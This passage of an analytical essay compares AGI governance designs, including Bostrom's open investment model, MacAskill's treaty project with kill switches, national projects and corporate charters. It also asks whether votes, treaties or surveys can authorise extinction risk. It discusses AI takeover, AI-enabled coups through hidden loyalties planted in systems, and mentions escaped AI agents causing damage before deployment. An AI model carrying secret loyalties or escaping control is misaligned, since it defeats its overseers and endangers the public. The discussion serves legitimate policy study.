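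The model also depends on the United States keeping its word. One commenter thought President Trump had made this impossible. Bostrom replied that foreigners still buy plenty of American assets, which suggests they trust the country's financial promises. But paying interest on a bond is a much smaller test of a government's word than leaving a superintelligence in private hands.

The argument for open global investment is mainly that it would be fair and help avoid conflict. It could also lower the risk from AGI if rivals who owned shares felt less need to race, or if one company were so far ahead that it could pause without being overtaken. If several companies were competing, one that refused to build something dangerous might only leave the profits to another. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. When a commenter asked about an AGI that tried to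 take over the world on its own, Bostrom said that his proposal didn't particularly address this, and that every governance model had the same problem. A researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed with the second point, arguing that a plan to halt development does address it.

The researcher is right about halting, but Bostrom was comparing ways of building AGI, and he says the paper doesn't consider whether building it is desirable. He also writes that he doesn't have a very high level of conviction in the proposal. At most, he has shown that this might be the least bad way to organize the work if somebody is going to build AGI, and someone who thinks nobody should build it could accept his whole argument.

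### A coalition of democracies

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, would put governments in charge. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar argue that if AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. Corporate law was never designed to govern such a project. The chief executive might start ignoring the board, and even if he didn't, the largest shareholders would hold ultimate power. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that nobody has tested property law, which Bostrom trusts because it is old and well tested, as a way of controlling political power. They hold their conclusions weakly and say that the possibility of a world government is only one of many things to consider.

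MacAskill sets out a plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

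The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that behaved well would share 10%, whether or not they joined, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

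MacAskill's proposed project would have a monopoly. Members would agree not to train any system with more than 10²⁷ computing operations outside the project without permission. Non-member countries that stopped training such systems would get a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Those that continued would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill wants a monopoly because a developer with no close rivals could stop for a few months at the most dangerous point. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks being able to start and stop is worth it.

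Much of the plan is meant to keep the United States from taking over. Half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two-thirds of them agreed. The model's rules would have to forbid loyalty to any one country or person. The arrangement would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

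The draft treaty could let the United States make every major decision alone. It requires only two-thirds of the votes for such a decision and leaves out the extra condition about the founders. If only issued voting shares count, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points already allotted, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds, until somebody buys the 23% set aside for later members. Its share of the votes would stay the same if companies bought all of that 23%, because their shares carry no votes. The other founders would then have no veto, though MacAskill could easily put the missing condition back.

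His hope that a powerful country would accept limits has some precedent. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of Intelsat's votes, and important decisions needed at least another 12.5%. Countries took only two years to set the organization up, partly because they left the hardest questions for later. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate, even though it expected to lose influence, and a permanent agreement in 1973 capped its share at 40%. But a superintelligence might make its owner strong enough to ignore everyone else, which satellites had not done for the United States. Forethought lists as an open question whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with such an advantage.

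The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way for more than one country to have a real say. He and Hadshar also give an argument against letting everyone vote. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. That may be a reason to fear a global majority, although 31% is also worrying.

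The girl in Azerbaijan would do better under this plan than under Bostrom's, at least on paper. If about 190 countries qualified for the 10%, her country would receive roughly 0.03% of the equity without paying anything. It would have no vote unless it joined, and no seat on the governing board unless it held more than 1% of the investment. MacAskill argues that the plan would lower the risk by making a pause possible and, less convincingly, that it would make the decision fairer than an American one would be.

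### One national project

Supporters of a single national project mainly claim that it would be safer, because companies in the same country would stop racing one another and the government could protect one set of systems instead of several. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. They are unsure about racing with China, which might respond with a bigger project of its own and try harder to steal the American one. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

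Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would have no rivals to check it. Engineers at competing companies understand the technology and have good reason to point out when another company is hiding something. Competition also pushes companies to offer their best systems to the public. A national project could imitate some of this by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But the government would be following these rules by choice, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough. Their best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain.

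MacAskill's monopoly faces the same objection, and he lists the concentration of power among his main hesitations. A monopoly makes it easier to stop a dangerous system, but it also makes the people in charge harder to stop. Anyone choosing between these designs has to weigh those two risks.

At its best, a national project would give its country's citizens a say through elections, but everyone else would be in as much danger and have no say.

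### Charters that bind the owners

A company can also try to limit itself. Directors of ordinary companies have some freedom to put other things ahead of immediate profit, but those of a public benefit corporation, a legal form in Delaware and other American states, have more. They must balance the shareholders' interests against a public mission written into the charter. Shareholders can sue if the directors neglect the mission, but the general public can't.

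Other designs take some power away from investors. In 2023 Anthropic described a trust whose members would own no stake in the company but would eventually choose most of its directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders could change this. OpenAI's 2025 reorganization left a nonprofit foundation with the power to appoint and remove the directors of its business. Some AI companies have capped investors' profits, or promised to stop competing and help a rival under certain conditions.

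These structures are meant to lower risk by making it easier for directors to refuse a profitable but dangerous project. They do much less for fairness, because the people at risk don't choose the trustees. They may also conflict with Bostrom's wish for investors from around the world. He imagines a company having to tell Wall Street that it gave up billions because there was a 40% chance that its models were conscious. A private company with carefully chosen investors could do that more easily than one that had sold shares worldwide.

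### A machine that does as it is told

All of these designs assume that the people in charge can control the system. But a system that did exactly what its owners wanted could be a greater political danger than one that sometimes refused. Kulveit and his co-authors worried that governments would stop needing people. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the same change could make coups easier, because even a dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders.

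Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to try to seize power with AI are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials, even in established democracies. They describe three ways AI would make this easier. Leaders could have a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system that appeared to serve everyone. And a few people could keep the most powerful AI abilities, such as hacking and weapons design, for themselves.

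Technical progress on safety wouldn't remove this danger, and might make it worse. Once engineers know how to make machines obey, the risk that they won't should fall, but the risk that someone will misuse obedient machines returns whenever a new person takes charge. A company or government might have two good leaders and then a tyrant.

Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several different groups, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The last measure is hard to combine with a monopoly. MacAskill's answer is to build the AI so that it would refuse to help any one country or person take over. But people who need to correct or shut down a faulty system need it to obey them. Someone would have to decide how to tell an official who is switching it off for safety from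 one who is clearing the way for a coup, and its makers would have to teach it that difference.

### Who could refuse a 5% risk

Suppose engineers want to train a new system, and their best estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that would amount to 400 million expected deaths. Who could say no to the training depends on how the system of governance is designed.

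| Design | Who could start the training | Who could refuse | Who has no direct say |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company with a binding charter** | Its executives and directors | The directors, or trustees who replace them; the government, if the law covers training | The general public |
| **Open global investment** | AGI Corp, if the host government permits it | AGI Corp or the host government; perhaps a group of countries with kill-switch keys | People outside the host country who own no shares |
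| **National project** | The president or a government agency | The legislature, if it knows about the project and can cut off the money | Everyone abroad |
| **CERN for AGI** | A council of member countries | Half of the members, if each has one vote | Countries outside the project |
| **Intelsat for AGI** | The United States, with 52% of the votes | The United States; the other founders, if they can use the kill switches | Countries outside the project |

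The last row may be surprising, because much of MacAskill's plan is about limiting American power. His list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not starting a training run, so a simple majority could start one. That is a serious gap if a system can do damage before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's escaped agents did. The draft treaty does require a policy, approved by two-thirds of the votes, on when development may continue. If that policy forbade training at a 5% risk, the United States couldn't simply outvote the others. Adding large training runs to the list of major decisions would be simpler.

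Under open global investment, owning shares would give investors little influence over a particular training run, because shareholders usually elect directors and don't vote on individual projects. A foreign fund that objected to the run could vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but the training might be over by then.

How much safety extra vetoes add depends on who holds them. Suppose two bodies would each approve a reckless project half the time. If they judge independently, both will approve it only a quarter of the time. If a shared fear of China leads them to make the same mistakes, the second veto adds nothing. And if everyone with a veto approves a project with a 5% risk, their agreement doesn't reduce that risk.

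### The four cases

The authorised project with a one-in-a-million risk is the easiest to accept, but supporters of these designs would still ask who had authorised it. Bostrom might be satisfied with permission from the company and the host government. MacAskill would want several democracies to agree, and to keep the power to change their minds. People who fear a coup would also ask who the machine obeyed. If the one-in-a-million figure includes the chance of a permanent dictatorship, that danger is already very small, but a leader could still use the machine to rig an election or silence critics.

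The same low-risk project would break the rules of both models if it were unauthorised. MacAskill's treaty would forbid a company in a member country from training a system above the limit without permission, even if the company could prove the system was safe. Someone who wanted the right form of control only because it lowered the risk would have little reason to object to the project, unless allowing one exception encouraged more dangerous developers to attempt the same thing.

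None of these designs automatically rules out the authorised project with a one-in-ten risk. Two-thirds of the votes could approve it under MacAskill's plan, and a company and a government could approve it under Bostrom's. If that happened, anyone who chose the design for its safety would have to conclude that the design had failed. Those who chose it for its fairness could still defend the decision, but under every design the project would endanger people who had no say in it.

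Supporters of every design would reject the unauthorised project with a one-in-ten risk, and under most designs they would expect a government to stop it. The exception is a national project, where the unauthorised developer might be the government itself. If a president started the project in secret, as Roosevelt did with the atomic bomb, the legislators who could cut its funding might not know it existed.

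## Whether a collective decision can authorise the risk

A president who built AGI in secret would be risking the lives of people who hadn't agreed to it. If the president first held a referendum and won, the people who voted no still wouldn't have agreed. Nobody can get separate agreement from all eight billion people, because a single refusal would stop the project, which is the problem Hansson raises. The only agreement anyone could realistically get is collective, such as a law, a vote or a treaty. Some people think that would make the risk acceptable, and others think it would change nothing.

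### Why a vote binds the people who lose it

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano defends majority rule as a fair way to settle disagreements. He argues that people who share a society disagree about how to run it, and that everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests. Someone who imposes even a wise decision on the rest treats their judgment as inferior, while an equal vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see. But a majority loses its authority if it takes away a minority's vote or basic freedoms.

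On this view, a lawful vote for a project with a one-in-ten risk carries real weight. The people who voted yes face the same danger as everyone else, so they aren't treating those they outvoted as inferiors. But a right not to be killed looks at least as basic as a right to free speech, so the limit may apply here too. Christiano also thinks equal votes are fair only when people have roughly equal stakes, and the healthy twenty-year-old has sixty years to lose while the dying patient has a few months.

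David Estlund objects that fairness alone can't explain democracy's authority, because flipping a coin is also fair. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he compares democracy to a jury. A jury's verdict normally binds people even when it is mistaken, because a trial is a procedure that people can reasonably accept and that tends to get the right answer. He also warns against assuming that people who know more are entitled to rule. An AI company's engineers may understand the danger better than any voter, but that doesn't give them authority over the voter's life.

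On Estlund's view, then, a vote for the one-in-ten project could bind those who voted against it if elections were reasonably good at judging such risks. That would be hard to show, since no electorate has ever judged one. American juries must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, partly because a wrongful conviction is so bad. By that standard, 51% of the vote is very little support for risking extinction.

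Richard Arneson thinks only results matter. In *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), he argues that nobody has a basic right to political power, because it is power over other people and needs good results to justify it. If he is right, approving the one-in-ten project doesn't make it better, and a safe, beneficial project needs a vote only if voting helps keep it safe. Someone with this view could still respect a mistaken vote because countries that respect votes do better in the long run, but that reason wouldn't apply if the mistake led to extinction.

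### Risking the lives of people who voted no

Democracies have sometimes forced people to risk death. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, most of them draftees, and more than 400,000, about one in 40, died. Most people think the draft was legitimate. If they are right, a majority can sometimes legitimately impose a serious risk of death on people who object.

The draft is a weak precedent for AGI, though. Congress drafted soldiers to meet a danger that already existed, while a vote to build AGI would create one. (Bostrom could answer that everybody already faces death from old age.) The draft also exempted children and the sick, and it let conscientious objectors serve without fighting. The risk from AGI would fall on everybody, and a one-in-ten risk is four times what those soldiers faced.

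A majority might also accept a risk that is good for its own members and bad for everyone else. Taking a 50% risk of extinction for 20 extra years of life, the gain in Bostrom's modest case, is a good bet for someone with five years left and a bad one for someone with 60. In a country where most voters were old, everyone could vote sensibly in their own interests and the young would still lose badly. Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote would protect only a large minority.

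### One country deciding for everyone else

About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. A bare majority of them is about 78 million people, or 1% of the world's population.

Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that a vote can't settle who is entitled to vote, because someone has to decide that before the first vote. He thinks it best to include everyone whose interests the decision might affect. Since almost any decision might affect almost anyone, he concludes that in principle nearly everyone in the world should have a say in nearly everything. That conclusion seems absurd for an Ohio school budget but is much more plausible for AGI, because human extinction would affect someone in Azerbaijan as much as anyone in California.

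Goodin's principle applies to a ban as well. If AGI could cure cancer, a woman dying of cancer in Lagos has an interest in whether Americans forbid AGI, and she has no vote in Congress either. The principle implies that Americans shouldn't make the choice alone, but not which choice is right.

A treaty would bring in more people, but only through their governments. The governments of Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, would each sign once. A dictator's signature shows little about what his subjects would accept. A treaty is still much better than one country's decision, because every government has at least some reason to care whether its own people die.

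### Nuclear power and geoengineering

Some countries have put nuclear power to a direct vote, and losing such a vote is easier to accept when a later vote can undo it. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, against opening a finished reactor at Zwentendorf. The losing side accepted the result, and the reactor never ran. After a Swedish referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close every reactor by 2010, but later parliaments changed course and Sweden still has nuclear power.

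Austria's referendum couldn't protect Austrians from reactors elsewhere. In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout reached Austria, whose citizens had no say over Soviet safety. Many countries later agreed by treaty to consult their neighbors about projects that could cause serious pollution across a border, but they didn't give the neighbors a veto. So governments accept that one country may put another at some risk without its consent, but they were thinking of much smaller risks than extinction. A 2005 report by United Nations agencies estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, which is half the expected toll of the one-in-a-million project. Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are far higher.

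Solar geoengineering is closer to AGI in that a single country could do it to the whole planet. The usual proposal is to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In 2021 Harvard scientists wanted to test a balloon's equipment over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

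The balloon posed almost no physical danger, but the council objected to it as a step towards a technology that could change everyone's climate. People often object to training ever more powerful AI models for a similar reason. In 2010 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity agreed that large-scale geoengineering shouldn't go ahead without an adequate scientific basis. The agreement isn't binding and the United States never joined the convention, so it is a poor model for controlling a technology that one country could build alone.

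### Children and people not yet born

More than two billion people are too young to vote. Parents make most decisions for them, and the law gives parents a lot of freedom when a child is seriously ill but much less when the child is healthy.

Suppose a drug would add 20 years to the end of a healthy child's life but had a one-in-ten chance of killing her today. If she otherwise had 70 years left, she would gain 11 years on average. It is still hard to imagine any doctor agreeing to give it to her, even if her parents asked. If her parents may not take that risk for her, it is hard to see how a vote by strangers could authorise it.

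People who haven't been born can't vote or complain, though on a person-affecting view, extinction does them no wrong. But AGI could also leave later generations alive under rulers they can't remove, and they would have good reason to resent the voters who let that happen. Every constitution binds people who weren't alive to approve it, but they can usually amend it. Wales has a commissioner who speaks up for future generations, and a similar official could take part in decisions about AGI, but the Welsh commissioner can only advise and has to guess what future people would want.

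### Voters who don't have the facts

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a large group of poorly informed voters can still reach the right answer. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority of 1,001 voters will then be right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 49% chance, those figures fall to 26% and 2%. Estlund doubts that we can learn much about real elections from the theorem. Voters who have all seen the same advertisement aren't independent, and nobody knows whether each voter would be more or less than 50% likely to be right about AGI.

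Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults and tested their knowledge of current AI. Just under half correctly judged its ability to deceive people. Among the highest scorers, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest, so ignorance doesn't necessarily make people too fearful. But 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. How worried people are may therefore depend on what kind of knowledge they have.

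A vote can authorise only the risk that voters knew about. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one-in-a-million chance of death hasn't agreed to one with a one-in-ten chance, even if the surgeon misstated the risk by mistake. Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from tests inside AI companies, so a meaningful vote would need independent experts who could see the results and publish them. Even that might not be enough, because if some experts put the risk at 5% and others think extinction is almost certain, voters can't tell how much risk they are approving.

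### A well-behaved machine that nobody asked for

The 2023 online post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* extends the consent objection to AGI that works as intended. It gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who drags a short-sighted man into an alley, drugs him and performs successful laser surgery on his eyes. The man sees better, but the attacker has still harmed him by taking away his choice. In the same way, someone who used an obedient AGI to remake the world would override other people's beliefs and ways of life, even if those people ended up healthier and richer.

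The author then imagines a developer with a red button that will launch the machine. Each of the eight billion people alive is told what will happen and may shoot the developer to prevent it, without being punished. The author guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person's turn. States might react the same way, so even an AGI that its makers could fully control might start a war. The author therefore recommends specialised tools that leave people to choose the goals.

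The button works better as a warning about war than as a test of right and wrong. If only one person in 10,000 would shoot, that is still 800,000 people, and at least that many would probably shoot to stop almost any large change, including some very good ones. As a moral test, it would give a veto to any individual willing to shoot. The author accepts that people can't hold a worldwide referendum on every invention, and that very large benefits might outweigh the harm to people's choices if the odds of extinction were low enough.

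One commenter replied, much as Aaronson did about earlier inventions, that the argument would also condemn industrialisation, which nobody put to a vote. The commenter values a society in which people may build and sell new technologies as long as they obey the law, and argued that if one company sold an AGI that served only the company, customers could buy a better one from somebody else.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every important invention needs a vote. But industrialisation involved more authorisation than the reply suggests. In Britain, companies generally needed an act of Parliament to build a railway, and landowners could object and receive payment for their land. Most adults couldn't vote for that Parliament, but that is a flaw to regret rather than copy. Industrialisation also happened over generations, so people could form unions and pass factory laws as they discovered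 its harms.

The disagreement depends partly on how fast AGI would change things. If many companies had similar systems and those systems improved slowly, AGI would resemble another industrial revolution, and ordinary law might be enough. If one developer could pull far ahead within months, there might be no competitor for customers to turn to and no time to pass new laws. The commenter thought this unlikely, but accepted that AGI has distinctive features that justify developing it more slowly.

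### What legitimate authority would need

In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue that the public should decide whether anyone builds AGI, not only what safety rules the builders must follow. They call it "self-evidently undemocratic" for a few companies to pursue something so transformative on their own, and cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

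A company could reply that legislatures have already permitted AGI by not forbidding it, since people in a free country don't usually need a vote before doing something legal. That reply works for a new phone, because lawmakers have had decades to decide how to regulate phones. It was weak for AGI in 2024, when most legislatures had barely discussed whether to allow it. It is a little stronger now that the British government has considered a bill to ban superintelligence and declined to support it, though that decision falls far short of approving a one-in-ten chance of extinction.

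Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic input from democratic control. Some AI companies have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow. The companies still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers, and Lazar and Pascal expect investors with billions at stake to decide the rest. If the public did choose to build AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want close public oversight and a well-funded public project alongside the private ones. The oversight would give voters some control over private developers. The public project might give voters more expertise, but could also add another competitor to a race to build AGI.

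They think even an AGI that posed no threat to human survival could be unsafe for democracy. If it governed better than people, they would be strongly tempted to let it run schools and agencies, and eventually choose society's priorities. They also doubt that people would use the controls engineers gave them, because people who supervise automated systems tend to stop paying attention. So a vote to start wouldn't be enough, because institutions run by people would still have to be able to direct or stop the system years later, and be willing to use that power.

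### What the public has said

Recent American surveys show little sign that the public has chosen superintelligence. An earlier Bryson Gillette survey defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed likely voters and had many of them choose between policies. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a newer Bryson Gillette survey, which defined superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

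| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette: 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How developers should pursue superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute: 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
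| AI Policy Institute: same voters | A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute: same voters | A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Mousicos: 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |

The 64% in the 2025 survey includes 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, so only about a third of the public wanted to wait for proof of safety. In the same survey, 58% said that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to develop it. This gives some support to Decker's guess that people would gamble for immortality, but respondents weren't asked what chance of extinction they would accept in return.

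Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Three months later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. The wording of questions about danger also matters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* described a poll in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

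Surveys conflict on which age groups are more concerned about AI. The AI Policy Institute found more concern among people over 65 than among the young, while a poll for the Associated Press, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found more among people under 30 than among people over 60. The 58% who oppose *companies* building superintelligence might also include some who would accept a public laboratory building it.

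The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls the 2025 results a "clear mandate" for caution. They are good evidence of what Americans thought, but they aren't a mandate. The pollster chose the questions, and a few thousand people answered them, knowing their answers would have no direct effect. In a vote, every citizen can take part, both sides can argue beforehand, and someone has to carry out the result and be accountable for it. If 64% of a sample had wanted superintelligence as fast as possible, OpenAI still wouldn't have had permission to build it. Surveys can, however, undermine a company's claim that the public has silently agreed.

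A citizens' assembly would improve on a survey because its randomly chosen members hear from experts and discuss a question before giving advice. In 2024, a Belgian assembly of 60 people considered how Europe should handle AI, a broader question than whether anyone should build AGI. Ireland has shown how an assembly's advice can lead to a binding decision. In 2017, its citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion. The authority to make the change came from a referendum the next year, in which voters approved it.

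### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A lawful vote isn't enough to make the one-in-ten project permissible. Christiano's argument gives the result some authority over the citizens who took part, but it doesn't extend to foreigners or justify a gamble that parents couldn't take with one healthy child. Estlund's argument needs evidence that voters are good at judging this kind of risk, and Arneson's gives the vote no weight of its own. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures may still think the gamble is worth taking, but would have to justify it by those figures rather than by the vote.

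Not every risk to other people's lives requires a vote. If it did, it would have been wrong to sell the first car without one. In an emergency, even a large risk might be excusable without a vote. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and only AGI could deflect it, few people would blame a developer for building AGI without waiting for a referendum.

Without an emergency, the project with a one-in-a-million risk does seem to need authorisation, though mainly for a different reason. Ordinary safety laws might be enough to deal with a risk that small. But even a safe AGI could determine who has work, who has power and whether elections still matter. People are entitled to a say in that, and they would need to keep it after the machine was running. A vote in one country would still give the girl in Azerbaijan no say.

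## Whether it matters that someone else would build it

Several companies are trying to build AGI, though no electorate has voted for it and some of the companies' leaders say it could cause a catastrophe. When asked why they don't stop, these leaders often answer that someone else would build it, perhaps less carefully.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the fullest recent version of this answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he explained the thinking that led to Anthropic, which was that a careful company could leave the world facing less risk from AI than if the company didn't exist. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

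1. Other developers will build AGI whether or not this company does.
2. Some of them would build it less carefully, or put it to worse use.
3. If this company takes part, the total risk will be lower than if it stays out.
4. A company may do dangerous work if doing it lowers the total risk.
5. This company may therefore build AGI.

The first three premises are predictions and the fourth is a moral claim, so someone could accept all the predictions and still reject the conclusion.

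People often add that the careful company has to build AGI first, but Amodei denies that this is his strategy. He uses "race to the top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and letting competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. But he admits that this works better for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

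Someone who thinks AGI is worth building even if nobody else would build it doesn't need this argument. Amodei partly fits this description, because he expects enormous benefits and believes safe AI is possible, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He needs the argument to defend the pace of development. The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that a slower pace "would be better for the world". Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026) reports that when the moderator suggested companies could just slow down, he replied that they couldn't, because adversaries abroad were building "the same technology, at a similar pace".

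### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers were discussing this form of argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate. George is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job is straining the family and their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without such scruples who would push the research harder.

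Williams thought a utilitarian would find it obvious that George should take the post, because his family would have an income and the weapons research would go more slowly. If George refuses, knowing that the result will be worse, a utilitarian holds him responsible for that result. Williams called this "negative responsibility".

He thought the utilitarian answer was wrong and that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. He found it absurd to ask a man to set aside a conviction he has built his life around just because other people's plans have changed which action would produce the best overall outcome.

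Williams was more willing to accept the utilitarian answer in his other example. Jim, a traveler, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, but that this was not obvious.

An AI company has a weaker defense than Jim. The villagers are begging him to accept, whereas most of the people AGI would endanger haven't asked any company to build it. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, but a company that joins the race and causes a catastrophe might kill people who would have lived if it had stayed out.

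Williams's own objection doesn't give those people much protection, because it is about George's integrity. Someone who has spent his career trying to cure diseases with AI doesn't violate his convictions by building AGI. A view based on the rights of the people at risk protects them better. Suppose the taxi driver who jumps the gap at a 1% risk says that another driver would have done it at 2%. If the family had to travel with one of them, they might well choose the first. But unless they actually made that choice, someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives can still object to the jump. On that view, the fourth premise is false, or at least holds only if the people at risk agree.

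George's situation also fits an individual engineer better than a company. The laboratory has one vacancy, so by filling it George keeps the keener chemist out. But a new AI company doesn't take its rival's place, because the rival carries on and now has a competitor to beat.

### Glover on making no difference

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to judging acts by their results, examined the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. He noticed that if this excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse a hired killer or an overseer in a gas chamber as well, since somebody will always take those jobs.

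The usual reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but Glover didn't think this helped, because the answer depends on what counts as the same. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on weapons, but nothing would change if scientists took such jobs only when an equally good replacement was waiting. Ignoring what other people will do can also be disastrous. A country that disarmed because it would be good if every country did so might be the only one to disarm, and be destroyed.

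Glover preferred to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful, and a public refusal may make such work less respectable. If he takes the job while campaigning against it, people will think he is a hypocrite. If he takes it planning to work slowly, he has to keep up a lie for years, which may make him less honest elsewhere. These effects are usually a good reason to refuse, but a scientist with a large family, no other prospects and little influence might do more good by accepting.

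The heads of AI companies have great influence, so their choices could have large side effects. Even one employee's refusal can matter. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, reportedly because he feared that AI companies were "racing to build systems they won't be able to control", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Someone else could presumably do his work, but Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks safety concerns went mainstream after Coxon resigned.

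Glover also explained why a small contribution to a harm isn't zero. He imagined 100 bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have done no harm, yet the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. Likewise, if ten AI companies each bring AGI forward by a month, each company's month counts, because less time for safety work means more risk.

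Glover had little patience for people who refuse only to keep their own hands clean, since others may suffer as a result. If Jim let twenty people die to protect his integrity, Glover would think he cared too much about his own virtue. Glover also doubted that anyone could write a workable list of absolute prohibitions. This is a fair challenge to people who reject the fourth premise, though they can prohibit taking a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone without having a complete list.

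### When joining the race lowers the risk

Someone who judges by results should accept the argument if the third premise is true. Whether it is true depends on two opposite effects. A careful company may make the leading project safer, but it also adds a competitor, which speeds up the race.

Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a careless one will build AGI first with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful company joins, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, and its own system would carry a risk of only 10%. Without any effect on speed, joining would cut the total risk to

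0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

Now suppose that the faster race leaves everyone less time for safety research and adds *s* percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The total becomes 16% + *s*. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if *s* is less than 4 points:

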